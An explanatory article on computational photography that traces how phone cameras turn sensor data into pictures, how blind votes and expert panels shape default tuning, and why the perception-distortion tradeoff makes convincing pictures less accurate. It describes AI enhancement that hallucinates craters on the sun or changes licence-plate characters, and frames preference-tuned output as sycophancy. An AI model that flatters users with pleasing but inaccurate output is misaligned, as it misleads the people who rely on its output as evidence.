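# When recording devices optimize for user approval at the expense of fidelity

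## What a phone camera records and what it adds

In computational photography, software makes a photograph from sensor data, usually by merging several exposures. Phones depend on it because they are too thin for the large lens and sensor that a dedicated camera uses to gather light. Manufacturers want the picture to match what was in front of the phone and to please the phone's owner, and usually one picture can do both.

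When owners of the Xiaomi 17 Ultra photographed the partly covered sun during the solar eclipse of 12 August 2026, some of their pictures showed craters on it. According to Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography*, the phone's "Supermoon Mode" had turned on automatically and added a lunar texture to the disc. Notebookcheck's *Quite embarrassing for Leica* (2026) noted that Samsung, Google and Oppo phones in the same comparison did not have this problem. The error was obvious because the sun has no craters, but when a phone photograph looks normal, it is harder to tell which parts came from the scene and who decided how the rest would look.

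### From the sensor to the file

A phone's sensor is a grid of light detectors measuring about 5 by 4 millimetres. Each detector sits behind a red, green or blue filter and produces a single number. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Google and York University, a phone's aperture admits about a hundredth of the light that a typical single-lens reflex camera collects. With so little light, the numbers are noisy. They vary randomly from pixel to pixel, partly because of the electronics and partly because light arrives in discrete photons.

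The remedy is to take several pictures in quick succession. Most manufacturers keep their methods secret, but *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras* (Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues, 2016) describes the whole of HDR+, the system that Google shipped on its Nexus phones. At each press of the shutter, HDR+ captures two to eight frames, all at the same short exposure, dark enough that bright areas keep their detail. Each frame is a measurement of light, but the exposure is chosen before the burst begins and depends on human judgement about how a picture ought to look. Over several years, Google's engineers collected about 4,500 scenes and adjusted each by hand until it looked as natural as possible. To set the exposure, the software compares the viewfinder image with this collection, gives extra weight to regions with faces, and blends the settings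 of the closest matches.

The software then picks one frame as the base and aligns all the others to it. HDR+ picks the sharpest of the first three. *Project Indigo* (Levoy and Kainz, 2025) describes Adobe's experimental camera app, which normally picks the last frame captured before the user pressed the button. This choice determines the photo's composition and the moment it shows, including whether a child's eyes are open or where a ball is.

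To align the frames, HDR+ cuts the base frame into small tiles and searches each other frame for the shift that makes its tile match best. Merging is more cautious than plain averaging. For each tile the software computes

$$\tilde T_0(\omega)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z=0}^{N-1}\Big[(1-A_z(\omega))\,T_z(\omega)+A_z(\omega)\,T_0(\omega)\Big],\qquad A_z(\omega)=\frac{|D_z(\omega)|^2}{|D_z(\omega)|^2+c\,\sigma^2}$$

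where $T_0$ is the tile from the base frame, $T_z$ the matching tile from frame $z$ of the $N$ frames, and $\omega$ a spatial frequency, meaning a pattern of a given fineness. $D_z$ is the difference between the two tiles, $\sigma^2$ the noise that the engineers' sensor model predicts, and $c$ a constant they set. If the tiles differ by much less than noise would explain, $A_z$ is near zero and the software averages them. If they differ by far more, probably because something moved, $A_z$ is near one and the base frame stands.

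Merging frames divides the noise by the square root of the number of frames, so merging nine cuts it to a third. Every value in the merged image still comes from light that reached the phone's sensor within about a second. But merging can go wrong, as in an example from Hasinoff and colleagues where benches show faintly through the head of a person walking past them.

The merged image does not yet have full colour, and HDR+ first adjusts its white balance. The software estimates the colour of the light in the scene and scales the red, green and blue values so that grey objects come out grey. The sensor cannot distinguish white paper under an orange lamp from orange paper under a white one, so this step always relies on an assumption. Delbracio and colleagues describe how cameras' assumptions failed during California's wildfires, when nearly all cameras, tuned for normal conditions and pleasing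 pictures, could not capture the dark orange of the smoke-filled skies.

The next step is demosaicing, in which the software fills in the two colours out of three that each pixel did not measure. It estimates them from neighbouring pixels, following any edges it finds to avoid blurring across them. Delbracio and colleagues joke that a naive consumer might be shocked to learn that two thirds of the image is "made up". The fraction is right, though the software derives the missing values from measurements a pixel or two away.

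Noise reduction replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels that resemble it. Too little filtering leaves speckle, and too much removes the detail in hair, fabric and grass along with the noise. No measurement determines the right strength. In HDR+, the engineers tuned the filter's strength for fine and coarse patterns "to maximize subjective image quality".

Tone mapping compresses the range of brightness in a scene to fit what a file and a screen can hold. A global tone map applies one curve $s=T(r)$ to every pixel. Because the curve never falls, a brighter point in the scene never becomes darker in the picture than a dimmer one. Local tone mapping treats regions differently and can break that order. Levoy and Kainz show a picture of two people in front of a window, edited so that both their faces and the sunlit cliff outside are visible. The highlights on the man's jeans end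 up as bright as the sunlit grass, although the grass was brighter in the scene. HDR+ limits the compression to a factor of eight to avoid a cartoonish look. Only 4% of the 26,071 real scenes that Google used to check quality needed more compression than that.

Sharpening usually means subtracting a blurred copy of the image from the original and adding some of the difference back, giving $u+\kappa(u-G_\sigma u)$, where $u$ is the image and $G_\sigma u$ its blurred copy. The edges were already in the image, but their contrast after sharpening depends on $\kappa$, which engineers set by trial.

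The phone then adjusts the picture according to what it shows. One of HDR+'s last steps shifts bluish cyans and purples towards light blue and strengthens blues and greens generally, to make skies and vegetation "look more appealing". That step responds only to colour, but Levoy and Kainz write that most later camera apps also recognise the contents of the scene and then lighten faces, smooth skin and turn skies bluer. Finally, JPEG compression discards detail to save space.

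These steps are becoming harder to tell apart. *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (2026) describes a single trained network that takes over most of the chain, from demosaicing and merging to sharpening, and *LatentBurst* (2026) presents a merging network that runs in real time on mobile devices. The same jobs get done, but an engineer can't look up $\kappa$ to find out how strongly such a network sharpens.

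### Why "unprocessed" cannot be the standard

Software has processed every viewable digital photograph, so there is no untouched picture to judge all this against. Apple (2026), introducing a camera mode for verified pictures, points out that raw sensor values need demosaicing and lens correction before anyone can use them. Levoy and Kainz make the same objection to apps that advertise "zero-process" photography, since those apps must also demosaic the image and balance its colours.

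Shooting raw does not avoid this processing. The raw files from Adobe's app combine up to 32 frames. According to RedShark News' *Apple RAW 9 brings machine learning denoising to Core Image*, Apple's newest raw engine applies a learned noise filter during demosaicing, so even a photographer who develops a raw file by hand on Apple's software starts from a trained model's output.

Processing often brings a picture closer to the scene, so the number of processing steps is not a measure of fidelity. For example, a lens darkens the corners of the frame, and correction removes this darkening, which was not in the scene. Nine merged frames are also closer to the scene than any one of them. Fidelity therefore has to mean how closely a recording matches what was in front of the device, regardless of whether people like the result.

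That definition still leaves room for argument about brightness. In the picture of the two people by the window, correct relative brightness leaves the faces nearly black and the cliff nearly white, though a person standing in the room would have seen both. Hasinoff and colleagues wanted HDR+ to be faithful to the "appearance of the scene", which depends more on what a witness would see than on quantities of light. Night photography stretches the idea of faithfulness further. Delbracio and colleagues say its goal is often a pleasing image that conveys darkness, and they report that Google's night mode borrowed from the way painters render night, with shadows close to black and stronger colours. A range of renderings can therefore count as faithful in tone and colour, but there is only one right answer for the number of people in the room or the letters on a sign.

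### Three kinds of departure from the scene

Necessary rendering is the processing every picture needs: filling in the sensor's colour mosaic, assuming a colour for the light, and fitting the brightness range to a screen. It introduces errors, some of them permanent. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) treats tone mapping and colour correction in its test pipeline as reversible, and names noise reduction and demosaicing as the main sources of distortion. Tone mapping is reversible when it applies one simple curve to the whole image, but it is harder to undo when the curve varies across the image.

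Preference-driven processing uses much the same tools, but with settings that somebody chose because people liked the result. A tone curve is necessary, but how much contrast it adds is a matter of taste. Delbracio and colleagues describe groups of "golden eye" experts who tune colour tables by eye, and manufacturers who sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. The regional versions illustrate the role of preference, since the light in a scene does not depend on where the camera was sold. Levoy and Kainz attribute the "smartphone look" of bright, saturated, smoothed and sharpened pictures partly to consumer preference and partly to small screens that people view in bad light.

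The remaining kind is content supplied from outside the capture. This is usually detail generated from a model's prior, the patterns it learned from earlier examples before processing the current data. Zooming can produce both real and generated detail. At moderate zoom, a phone can merge a burst of frames, each shifted by a fraction of a pixel by the natural tremor of the hand. The extra detail is real because the sensor sampled the scene at more points. Delbracio and colleagues find that this works up to about 2× magnification. Beyond that, the software must enlarge a picture that lacks the information, and a generative model can fill the gap with whatever usually appears in such places.

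In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026), from Samsung's AI centre in Toronto and the University of Toronto, show that AI enhancement can change the content of a photograph. Enhancement turned the characters GQB on a licence plate into 608, and "mail" into "mall" in a photograph of distant print. It also turned a brown eye green. A low-light model brightened a code that a phone could scan and made it unreadable. The researchers consider most changes from enhancement harmless, a matter of crisper edges and textures, but they expect the risk to grow with the zoom factor. They tested public research models, because the intermediate images inside commercial phones are hard to obtain, and they picked the text examples by hand. The paper does not estimate how often phones on sale alter content in this way.

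The boundary is slightly blurry, because some older enlargement filters also learned from example pictures how edges tend to run, and so add a little outside information. But a filter designed to keep edges continuous cannot create a new letter. The useful test for any added detail is whether a viewer could mistake it for a fact about the scene.

### Sycophancy, bugs and hallucination

Sycophancy means giving people what they want to see or hear instead of what is accurate. The word implies that the inaccuracy is there because people approve of it, whether they show their approval through votes, ratings, sales or continued use. A bug, such as the benches showing through a passer-by's head, occurs when software fails to do what its makers intended, and normally nobody likes the result. Hallucination is content in an AI output that the source (for a camera, the capture) does not support, whatever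 the cause.

Hallucination describes the output and sycophancy describes the reason for it, so they can occur together or separately. Smoothing skin because customers prefer it is sycophantic, but it isn't a hallucination if it only removes pores and adds nothing. The altered licence plate is a hallucination that no user asked for, though user approval may have contributed indirectly if the manufacturer adopted the enhancing model because buyers like sharp zoom pictures.

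All three terms are relevant to the eclipse photographs. Treating the sun as the moon was a bug, and the craters were a hallucination. Whether the mode itself is sycophantic depends on why Xiaomi built it and kept it, which we can't tell from the photographs. The diagnosis matters because the remedies conflict. Fixing a bug pleases everybody. *I can’t stop laughing at these failed viral smartphone eclipse photos* (Digital Camera World, 2026) covers a thread in which one user said, in effect, that switching the mode off had fixed the problem.

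A manufacturer that corrects a sycophantic setting has to remove something customers liked. A classifier that never confused the sun with the moon would have ended the complaints without changing how the mode treated real moons.

### Keepsake and evidence

How much this matters depends on what the photograph is for. In *An AI playground for the Project Indigo camera app*, Levoy (2026), who helped build both HDR+ and Adobe's app, argues that whether an edit is fair or misleading depends on what the person does, who receives the picture and how the sender presents it. He gives the example of adding motion blur to a picture of himself cycling and sending it to his children, who aren't fooled and answer "Cute, Dad."

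Senders can warn recipients about edits they made themselves. They may not know about processing inside the camera, in which case they can't warn anyone about it. Hasinoff and colleagues wrote that people using HDR+ were unaware even of taking a burst of photos.

People don't always know what a picture will be used for when they take it. Someone photographs a street party, and a month later an insurer wants to know which car stood by the gate. The photo is now evidence, but the phone processed it as a keepsake. Smoothing that flattered a face would also fade a bruise. A generative model can improve the snapshot by sharpening a license plate, but Masud and colleagues warn that someone could use the sharpened plate as evidence against the owner of a car that was never there.

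A keepsake photo succeeds if it pleases the people who were present, and their memories can correct its errors. A photo used as evidence goes to people who were absent and have nothing to check it against, and they may care about the small or faint details that noise reduction removes and generative zoom invents. Delbracio and colleagues similarly distinguish a "pretty" picture from an "informative" one, with medical diagnosis as their example, and add that phone makers do not build or tune their cameras to take informative pictures.

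So a processed photograph can be good evidence on one point and worthless on another. The picture of the street party may reliably show that a dark car stood by the gate, because thousands of measured pixels support that, and still show a wrong letter on its plate.

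## How people's preferences shape camera tuning

One way to choose a camera's contrast, colour and brightness settings is to find out which pictures people like. Colour scientists were doing this for film and print decades before phones had cameras, and they found that people fairly consistently prefer colours somewhat stronger than the real ones.

### Colours people remember

Memory colours, the colours that people associate with familiar things, may be part of the explanation. In an experiment published in 1960, fifty observers looked through 931 colour chips and picked the ones that matched their memory of ten natural objects. For all ten objects, the average choice differed from the real colour. Observers remembered grass as greener and bricks as redder than they really are, and they remembered most colours as lighter and more saturated (further from grey). In a 1983 experiment, every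 participant remembered objects as more saturated than they were and also preferred them that way.

The evidence on skin is more mixed. One early experiment found that people remembered many objects as more strongly coloured than they were, but not skin, sand or concrete. *Image Quality Factors Influencing Selfie Preference* (Han and Kwak, 2026) summarises later research in which people usually preferred faces slightly lighter, redder or more saturated than the real skin, though preferences differed between cultures. *Bias effects of short- and long-term color memory for unique objects* (Bloj, Weiß and Gegenfurtner, 2016) questions evidence of this kind because objects of one type come in many colours, so it isn't obvious which green a memory of grass should match.

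People prefer strong colour even when they are not asked to remember colours. De Ridder (1996), in *Naturalness and Image Quality*, varied the saturation of photographs of natural scenes and asked people to judge how good and how natural each version looked. Both ratings rose with saturation and then fell, but people preferred more colourful pictures that they found somewhat unnatural. Catering to this taste is called preferred colour reproduction. *Memory Color Based Preferred Color Reproduction with Psychophysical Evaluation* (2008) defines it as a deviation from reproduction that aims at absolute colour accuracy.

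People's tolerance for wrong colours also depends on the object. *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance* (2022) comes from research on software that colours black-and-white photographs. Viewers gave higher scores to true colour photographs after a slight boost in colour, and lower scores after a larger boost or any reduction. They marked pictures down heavily when natural objects clearly had the wrong hue, but tolerated almost any hue in manufactured objects. A likely reason is that viewers know roughly what colour a leaf should be, but not what colour a stranger's car was. If so, a camera maker that relied on approval alone would learn about wrongly coloured lawns but not wrongly coloured cars, even though the car's colour might be all that matters to an insurer.

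### Brownlee's blind votes

Starting in 2018, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, known on YouTube as MKBHD, ran public tests of phone cameras that drew millions of votes. PetaPixel's *Results From This Blind Smartphone Camera Test Will Surprise You* (2020) describes the early tests, which were knockout tournaments. Every phone photographed the same subject from the same position, and Brownlee let the phone choose even the focus. His followers on Twitter and Instagram then saw two photos, labelled only with letters, and voted for the better one. The winning phone advanced to the next round, which used a new scene. This kind of poll is called a pairwise preference test.

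Brightness was the most consistent advantage. According to iClarified's *iPhone XS, iPhone X, Pixel 3 Knocked Out In First Round* (2018), voters in the first tournament picked the brightest photo with the most contrast nine times out of ten, even when it lacked sharpness or accuracy. 9to5Mac's *iPhone X and XS lose to Pocophone and Blackberry in blind smartphone* reported that a BlackBerry knocked out Apple's newest iPhone with a brighter, warmer picture. A year later, Brownlee concluded that when all else is the same, "people are just going to pick the brighter photo" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Annual ‘Blind Smartphone Test’ Proves that the Brighter Photo Always Wins Online*, 2019).

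In the 2020 votes, when two photos matched in content and brightness, people chose the one with slightly more saturation. Brownlee suspected that iPhones had lost in the first round every year because their bluish white balance gave skin like his an odd hue. He guessed that Apple could get away with the blue cast because it shows less on fairer skin and makes skies look better.

Brownlee told his viewers in the same video, "This isn't a scientific test at all." A single unlucky photo could eliminate a phone. Social media compression hid much of the sharpness that better cameras offered, and in the 2020 final one pair of photos looked different on Twitter than on Instagram, and the votes on the two platforms differed notably. Voters also saw the photos side by side, which makes a difference in brightness easy to see. Phone owners seldom make that comparison when looking through their own albums.

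The voters also had not seen the scene, so their votes measure user approval and can't establish how accurate the winning photo was. If most of the phones had underexposed the scene, the brighter photo might also have been the more accurate one.

In 2022 Brownlee replaced the knockout with a website that showed people pairs of photos and turned their choices into ratings. More than 600,000 people took part, according to *Here's how iPhone 14 Pro ranks in MKBHD's blind camera test* (Potuck, 2022). The following year's test used three pictures of Brownlee from each phone, taken in daylight, in low light and in portrait mode (9to5Google, *Pixel 7a, 8 Pro, and Fold sweep blind camera test*, 2023). The phones were on their default settings (Android Central, *Google Pixels and foldables shine in MKBHD's blind smartphone camera test*, 2023), so people were voting on the manufacturers' choices.

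| Year | Phones | Votes | Format | Winner | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 6 million | Knockout | Huawei Mate 20 Pro | 9to5Mac |
| 2019 | 16 | 6 million | Knockout | Samsung Galaxy Note 10+ | PetaPixel |
| 2020 | 20 | Over 10 million | Knockout | Asus Zenfone 7 Pro | PetaPixel |
| 2021 | 16 | Not stated | Knockout | Google Pixel 5a | 9to5Google |
| 2022 | 16 | Over 20 million | Elo rating | Google Pixel 6a | Potuck |
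| 2023 | 20 | Not stated | Elo rating | Google Pixel 7a | 9to5Google |

### From votes to a rating

The Elo system, which chess players use, gives every competitor a number $R$. Applied to photographs, it predicts that photo A beats photo B with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After each vote, A's rating changes by $K(S-P)$, where $S$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and the constant $K$ sets the size of the change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

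If A leads by 100 points, then $P=1/(1+10^{-0.25})$, or about 0.64, so A should win 64% of its pairings with B. With $K$ at 32, A gains 11.5 points for a win and drops 20.5 for a loss. If A does win 64% of the time, the gains and losses cancel, and the lead stays near 100 points.

Substituting $s=R\ln(10)/400$ turns the formula into $P=e^{s_A}/(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})$. This is Bradley–Terry, a standard statistical model for analysing paired choices. Chatbot developers use it to train reward models, which are programs that score answers by how much people would like them.

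A mild preference can produce a very stable ranking when enough people vote. Suppose two photos differ only in brightness, and 64% of people prefer the brighter one. A single vote is weak evidence of the overall preference, since more than a third of voters choose the darker photo. But 20 million votes spread evenly over every pairing of 16 phones in three kinds of scene come to about 55,000 votes per pair in each kind of scene. If the votes are independent, that is enough to estimate the resulting 100-point rating lead to within about three points. A manufacturer that sees such a lead can raise the brightness of its default rendering until its rating stops improving.

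Making a photo brighter would stop improving its rating fairly soon. In the 2023 daylight test, the iPhone 15 Pro came last with a darker photo, rated 1187, but the Samsung Galaxy S23 came just above it at 1203 with an overexposed one. The winning Pixel 7a had a rating of 1735, which implies that its photo would beat the iPhone's in 96% of pairings. It led the second-placed Pixel Fold by only 14 points, which implies a win in 52% of pairings, so the two were nearly tied. The iPhone that finished last in daylight came first in low light. However many people vote, the ratings apply to a few particular photos and are a much weaker guide to how each phone performs elsewhere.

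The model also reduces everyone's taste to one number per photo. A 64% share could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers the brighter picture, or that 64% strongly prefer it and 36% strongly dislike it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating perceptual color preferences in smartphone photography*, warn that averages obscure such differences between people. To study these differences, they built a dataset of 1,000 scenes with 12 versions each. Some versions came from six flagship phones and the rest from systematic changes to processing settings. Twenty people compared every pair of versions within each scene.

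### DXOMARK's portrait panels

DXOMARK's *Smartphone portrait photography and skin-tone rendering study* reports a more controlled attempt to measure people's preferences. In the summer of 2023, DXOMARK, a company that tests image quality, photographed 405 scenes in Paris. It took each portrait with three flagship phones and had a professional take it with a dedicated camera, for a total of 1,620 pictures. The 123 judges were 30 professional photographers, 10 of the company's experts and 83 consumers who had also posed for the portraits.

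DXOMARK first had the judges choose the better of two pictures, then had them go through a set and reject any they would be unwilling to post on social media. The judges gave reasons at both steps. DXOMARK calculates a Satisfaction Index for each picture from its position on a scale derived from the paired choices and the percentage of people who rejected it. A picture that nobody rejects scores 100, one that more than half reject scores 0, and 70 or more counts as generally satisfactory. The company's description does not give the weight of each measure. Counting rejections can reveal that a sizeable minority dislikes a picture that wins most of its pairings, which an Elo rating misses.

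The index averaged 61 across all the portraits and in the mid-70s for the professional's pictures. Underexposed faces lowered it the most. People did not always prefer the brightest or most saturated version, and DXOMARK cautions that the version they preferred was not always the most natural or the most accurate in skin tone.

Satisfaction also fell in every group of judges as the skin of the person in the picture became darker. DXOMARK attributes this to the phones, which often set the exposure or white balance badly for darker-skinned people. Correcting a colour cast or an exposure that hides someone's features would please the judges and also make the picture more faithful to the person.

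DXOMARK also used the method in Shanghai and Riyadh. In Shanghai, 80 consumers and 10 local photographers judged 400 scenes from seven phones. They generally preferred brighter faces, as long as the skin did not look oily or too bright, and in most lighting they liked the Huawei and Vivo phones better than the professional's version. DXOMARK's *Understanding portrait preferences* describes the smaller Riyadh study, in which 75 people judged 90 scenes from four phones. They often preferred the neutral colours of a mid-range Google phone to the warmer colours of an iPhone 17 Pro, and they consistently rejected faces that were too bright or too dark.

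These three studies used different phones and scenes, so differences between their results may not come from differences between the cities. A 2025 project addressed this by showing people in Paris, Shanghai and Jeddah pictures from all three cities. DXOMARK concluded that a single tuning could satisfy all three groups, and Vivo's phones ranked near the top in each. But in one indoor scene the Parisians preferred warmer colour and the Shanghai panel more neutral colour, and on some images French and Chinese judges had opposite preferences. In these cases at least one group is choosing a picture that departs further from the scene, but the scores don't show which.

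### Comparing what people like with an error measurement

Few preference studies measure accuracy alongside liking. Qian (2026) did so in a small side experiment in *Where Does Personalization Reside in Photo Editing?*, a study of one professional's work in Adobe Lightroom. For each of 50 photographs, three models each proposed an edit, and the photographer chose a favourite without knowing which model had made it. Qian then compared the proposals with the photographer's original edit. The favourite was the closest of the three in exposure for 18.4% of the images and in overall colour for 14.3%. Picking at random would have given 33%.

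The result is striking but narrow. The photographer rejected all three versions of one image, so the percentages correspond to 9 and 7 pictures out of 49. The photographer also chose from simplified previews, and Qian calls the comparison exploratory. With only three models, a single model whose pictures were often attractive but seldom closest to the reference could produce most of the effect. Most importantly, the reference was the photographer's own earlier editing, not the scene, so the experiment can't show that people prefer unfaithful pictures. It does suggest that a standard measure of error can poorly predict which picture someone prefers, even when that person made the reference.

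Han and Kwak had twenty Koreans in their twenties take selfies with four phones under three kinds of light, with skin smoothing and similar features switched off, and rate the results. How much participants liked a picture correlated strongly with whether it "looks real" (0.83) and whether the skin looked like skin colour (0.87). Yet the phones rendered skin at a lightness of about 70 to 80, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), while earlier studies that measured real skin found averages near 60. The phones' skin colours were also generally more saturated than real skin.

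The measurements came from other people under other conditions, so Han and Kwak treat the comparison only as context. The differences between the cameras' average ratings were also not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the extra lightness contributed to people's liking. If the gap is real, though, asking customers whether a picture looks true to life would not reveal it. De Ridder's viewers could tell that the colours they liked were a little unnatural, but people rating their own faces may mistake a flattering version for an accurate one.

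### What manufacturers do with the results

Published sources document part of how people's tastes become default camera settings. Delbracio and colleagues described expert tuning and regional colour versions. DXOMARK offers manufacturers "actionable data and tuning guidelines" from its panels. Samsung's mobile division paid for Han and Kwak's selfie study.

How much any particular test influenced any particular phone mostly has to be inferred. The most suggestive case is Vivo. The Shanghai panel in 2024 disliked faces that looked oily or too bright, and in 2025 Vivo's scores rose after its phones began to produce softer contrast on faces, less shine and better-controlled highlights. Vivo may have been responding to DXOMARK's findings, its own research or customer complaints, and DXOMARK does not say which. Brownlee's votes offered manufacturers publicity worth competing for and clear evidence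 that voters favored brighter photos, but a phone whose photos later got brighter might have changed for other reasons, such as a better sensor.

Whether a default is sycophantic depends on the motive behind it, which is harder to document. Han and Kwak write that smartphone cameras "may intentionally enhance facial appearance", possibly to meet users' expectations. They suggest this only as a possibility, even though they had funding from a phone maker.

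### Taste as a legitimate aim

There is a good case for letting taste set the defaults. Most people buy a phone camera to take pictures of friends, children and holidays, and they are entitled to pictures they enjoy. When several renderings are equally faithful, choosing the one people like does not reduce fidelity. Someone has to choose the tone curve, and millions of customers are arguably a better authority than one engineer. The professional photographers in DXOMARK's study edited their pictures for appearance too, and nobody accuses them of deceiving their clients. Taste also limits how far tuning can go, because people dislike pictures that are too bright or too colourful.

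Those limits work only for faults that people notice in the pictures they are shown. At the end of September 2026, the German technology site ComputerBase published the result of its yearly readers' test, decided by 7,469 blind votes on photos of fifteen scenes in Berlin. *Das Xiaomi 17 Ultra hat die beste Smartphone-Kamera* (La Rocco, 2026) reports that the winner was the Xiaomi 17 Ultra, which seven weeks earlier had added craters to its image of the sun. The readers weren't wrong about the pictures they saw, but no scene in the test was the kind that had triggered the phone's moon mode.

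The case for tuning cameras to taste is also weaker when a single default has to serve people who want different things. At DXOMARK's discussion of its 2025 results, the photographer and journalist Cem Kıvırcık argued that manufacturers should always offer a standard or natural mode, because heavy smoothing and brightening often undermine authenticity. Other participants wanted tools that let users limit aggressive AI processing.

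Two phones released in 2026, the iPhone 18 Pro and the Pixel 11 Pro, let owners choose how their photos look. Bhutani (2026) compared the two systems over a month in *I tested the iPhone 18 Pro's and Pixel 11 Pro's photo styles*. Apple's Photographic Styles, which existed on earlier iPhones, now include controls for texture, glow and an imitation of film, along with a filter that softens skin. Owners can adjust or remove the styles after taking the picture. Google's Camera Looks are presets, such as Natural, Editorial and Velvet, that change the Pixel's usual contrast and colour. Bhutani preferred Apple's version because it offered more control and did not commit him to a look.

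An owner who picks a style such as Velvet knows that the picture has one, but most people don't realize that the default is a style too. The manufacturer designed all the options, and even one called Natural is not a measurement of the scene. Removing a style on an iPhone still leaves the rendering that Apple chose.

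## Why the most convincing picture is not the most accurate

In Brownlee's and DXOMARK's comparisons, the phones had captured enough light to show the subject, and the manufacturers' choices mostly affected how it looked. At long zoom, a phone often captures too little to show the subject clearly. Its software can either leave the picture blurred, which looks bad, or fill in plausible detail, which may be wrong. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that better engineering can't entirely remove this conflict. Once restoration software is as good as it can be, it can make pictures look more natural only by making them less accurate on average.

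### Accuracy and naturalness

The proof is about image restoration, which means computing an estimate $\hat X$ of an original image $X$ from a degraded version $Y$, such as a noisy, blurred or shrunken copy. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between the estimate and the original, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$, so low distortion means high fidelity if the original stands for the scene. Here $\Delta$ can be any measure that is zero for identical images and never negative. The most common is squared error, which averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

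Perceptual quality is the extent to which a restored image looks like a real one, whether or not it looks like the right one. Blau and Michaeli define it with a guessing game. An observer sees an image and has to say whether it is real or restored. The best possible observer is right with probability

$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{TV}(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

where $p_X$ describes how often each possible image occurs among real images, $p_{\hat X}$ describes the same thing for the software's output, and $d_{TV}$ is a distance that runs from 0, when the two match exactly, to 1, when they have nothing in common. If they match, the observer might as well toss a coin. Software could achieve this perfect score without even using its input, by returning a random real photograph every time.

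The function that links the two quantities is

$$P(D)=\min_{\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\,\le\, D}\; d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

Of all possible algorithms whose average error is at most $D$, one produces the output that is hardest to tell from real images. $P(D)$ measures how unnatural that output still is. Raising the limit $D$ can lower $P(D)$ but never increase it, because every algorithm that met the old limit also meets the new one.

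That argument allows $P(D)$ to be zero everywhere, which would mean there is no trade-off. Blau and Michaeli showed that this isn't true in general. When the degradation destroys information and only one estimate minimises the error, that estimate might produce natural images for one particular task, but arbitrarily small changes to the task can stop it from doing so. This holds for every measure of distortion, so choosing a different measure doesn't remove the trade-off, although it tends to be less severe for measures that capture similarity of meaning.

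The curve is also convex for most of the usual distances. This is because, if a coin toss decides which of two algorithms processes each image, the average error is halfway between theirs and the output is at least as natural as the average of the two. As a result, when software is already very accurate, making it slightly more accurate greatly reduces naturalness, and when its output already looks very natural, making it look slightly more natural adds a lot of error.

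### One uncertain pixel

Suppose that a pixel in the original was either white, with value 1, or black, with value 0. The blurred data make white 60% likely and black 40% likely. If the software outputs the value $g$, the expected squared error is

$$0.6\,(1-g)^2+0.4\,g^2$$

The expected squared error is lowest at $g=0.6$, a light grey, where it is $0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.36=0.24$. But real images of this kind contain only black and white, so an observer who knows this will spot the restored picture immediately.

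The software could always output white, the more likely value. The expected error then rises to 0.40, because the pixel is wrong 40% of the time. Each pixel now has a value that a real image could contain, but a large area of such pixels comes out solid white when about 40% of it should be black.

To look natural, the output has to contain black and white in the right proportions. The software can do this by choosing white at random 60% of the time and black 40% of the time. It then chooses black for a white original with probability $0.6\times0.4$ and white for a black original with probability $0.4\times0.6$, for a total error rate of 48%. Each mistake has a squared error of 1, so the expected squared error is 0.48.

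That is exactly twice the error of the grey pixel. Blau and Michaeli proved that a perfectly natural picture never needs to have more than twice the least achievable squared error. Software can always achieve this by choosing at random among the possible originals in proportion to their probability, as it did with the pixel. In many tasks, a different method can produce equally natural pictures with less error.

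Software can also stop partway. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates an exact formula for squared error that Freirich and colleagues proved in 2021:

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

$D^*$ is the lowest achievable error, and $P^*$ is the least-error estimate's distance from looking natural, this time measured by how far its values would have to move to match real ones. For the single pixel, $D^*$ and the square of $P^*$ are both 0.24. Halfway between the grey and the random choice, the software outputs either 0.8 or 0.3, and the expected error is 0.30. Going halfway towards a natural look therefore adds 0.06 to the error, and going the rest of the way adds another 0.18.

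Another advantage of the grey pixel is that it shows the viewer that the data were inconclusive, while a crisp white or black pixel hides this. Someone who trusts the randomly chosen pixel will be wrong 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who always assumes white. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) proves a related general result about software that restores an image so that a person or program can classify its contents, for example by deciding which letter is on a sign. No such software can minimise distortion, unnaturalness and classification errors all at once.

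Blau and Michaeli found the same behaviour in whole images. They assembled a picture from 100 small ones, each either a handwritten digit or blank, and added noise. The method that minimised squared error returned blurry digits, the equivalent of grey. The method that always chose the most probable original returned more blanks as the noise increased, much like the software that always chose white. They then trained a series of networks to remove the noise while producing images that a second network could not tell from real ones. The more weight they gave to this second goal, the sharper and less accurate the digits became.

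### How close real software comes to the limit

The trade-off applies only to software near the limit, and a poor method can become both more accurate and more natural-looking. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge images fourfold, using six measures of error. On every measure, no program combined very low error with a very natural look, and among the best programs, the more natural-looking ones made larger errors. The most natural-looking program had roughly twice the squared error of the most accurate one, which is about the increase given in the theorem.

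Newer programs can sacrifice much more accuracy to make a picture convincing. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest at a yearly image restoration workshop, in which 31 teams enlarged 100 shrunken photographs. The organisers ranked the teams once by accuracy, based on squared error, and once by a perceptual score that combines six automatic measures. The teams in second to ninth place for perceptual score were the eight least accurate. Honor's camera team, for example, came third for perceptual score and 24th for accuracy.

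Samsung's camera team won both rankings, which is consistent with the theorem because a team ahead of the field can lead in both respects without crossing the limit. The runner-up for perceptual score was about 8 decibels less accurate than Samsung's entry, which means more than six times the squared error. In principle, making a result perfectly natural should reduce accuracy by no more than 3 decibels. Most of the runner-up's loss therefore came from its method, so a camera maker can't justify every invented detail by citing the theorem.

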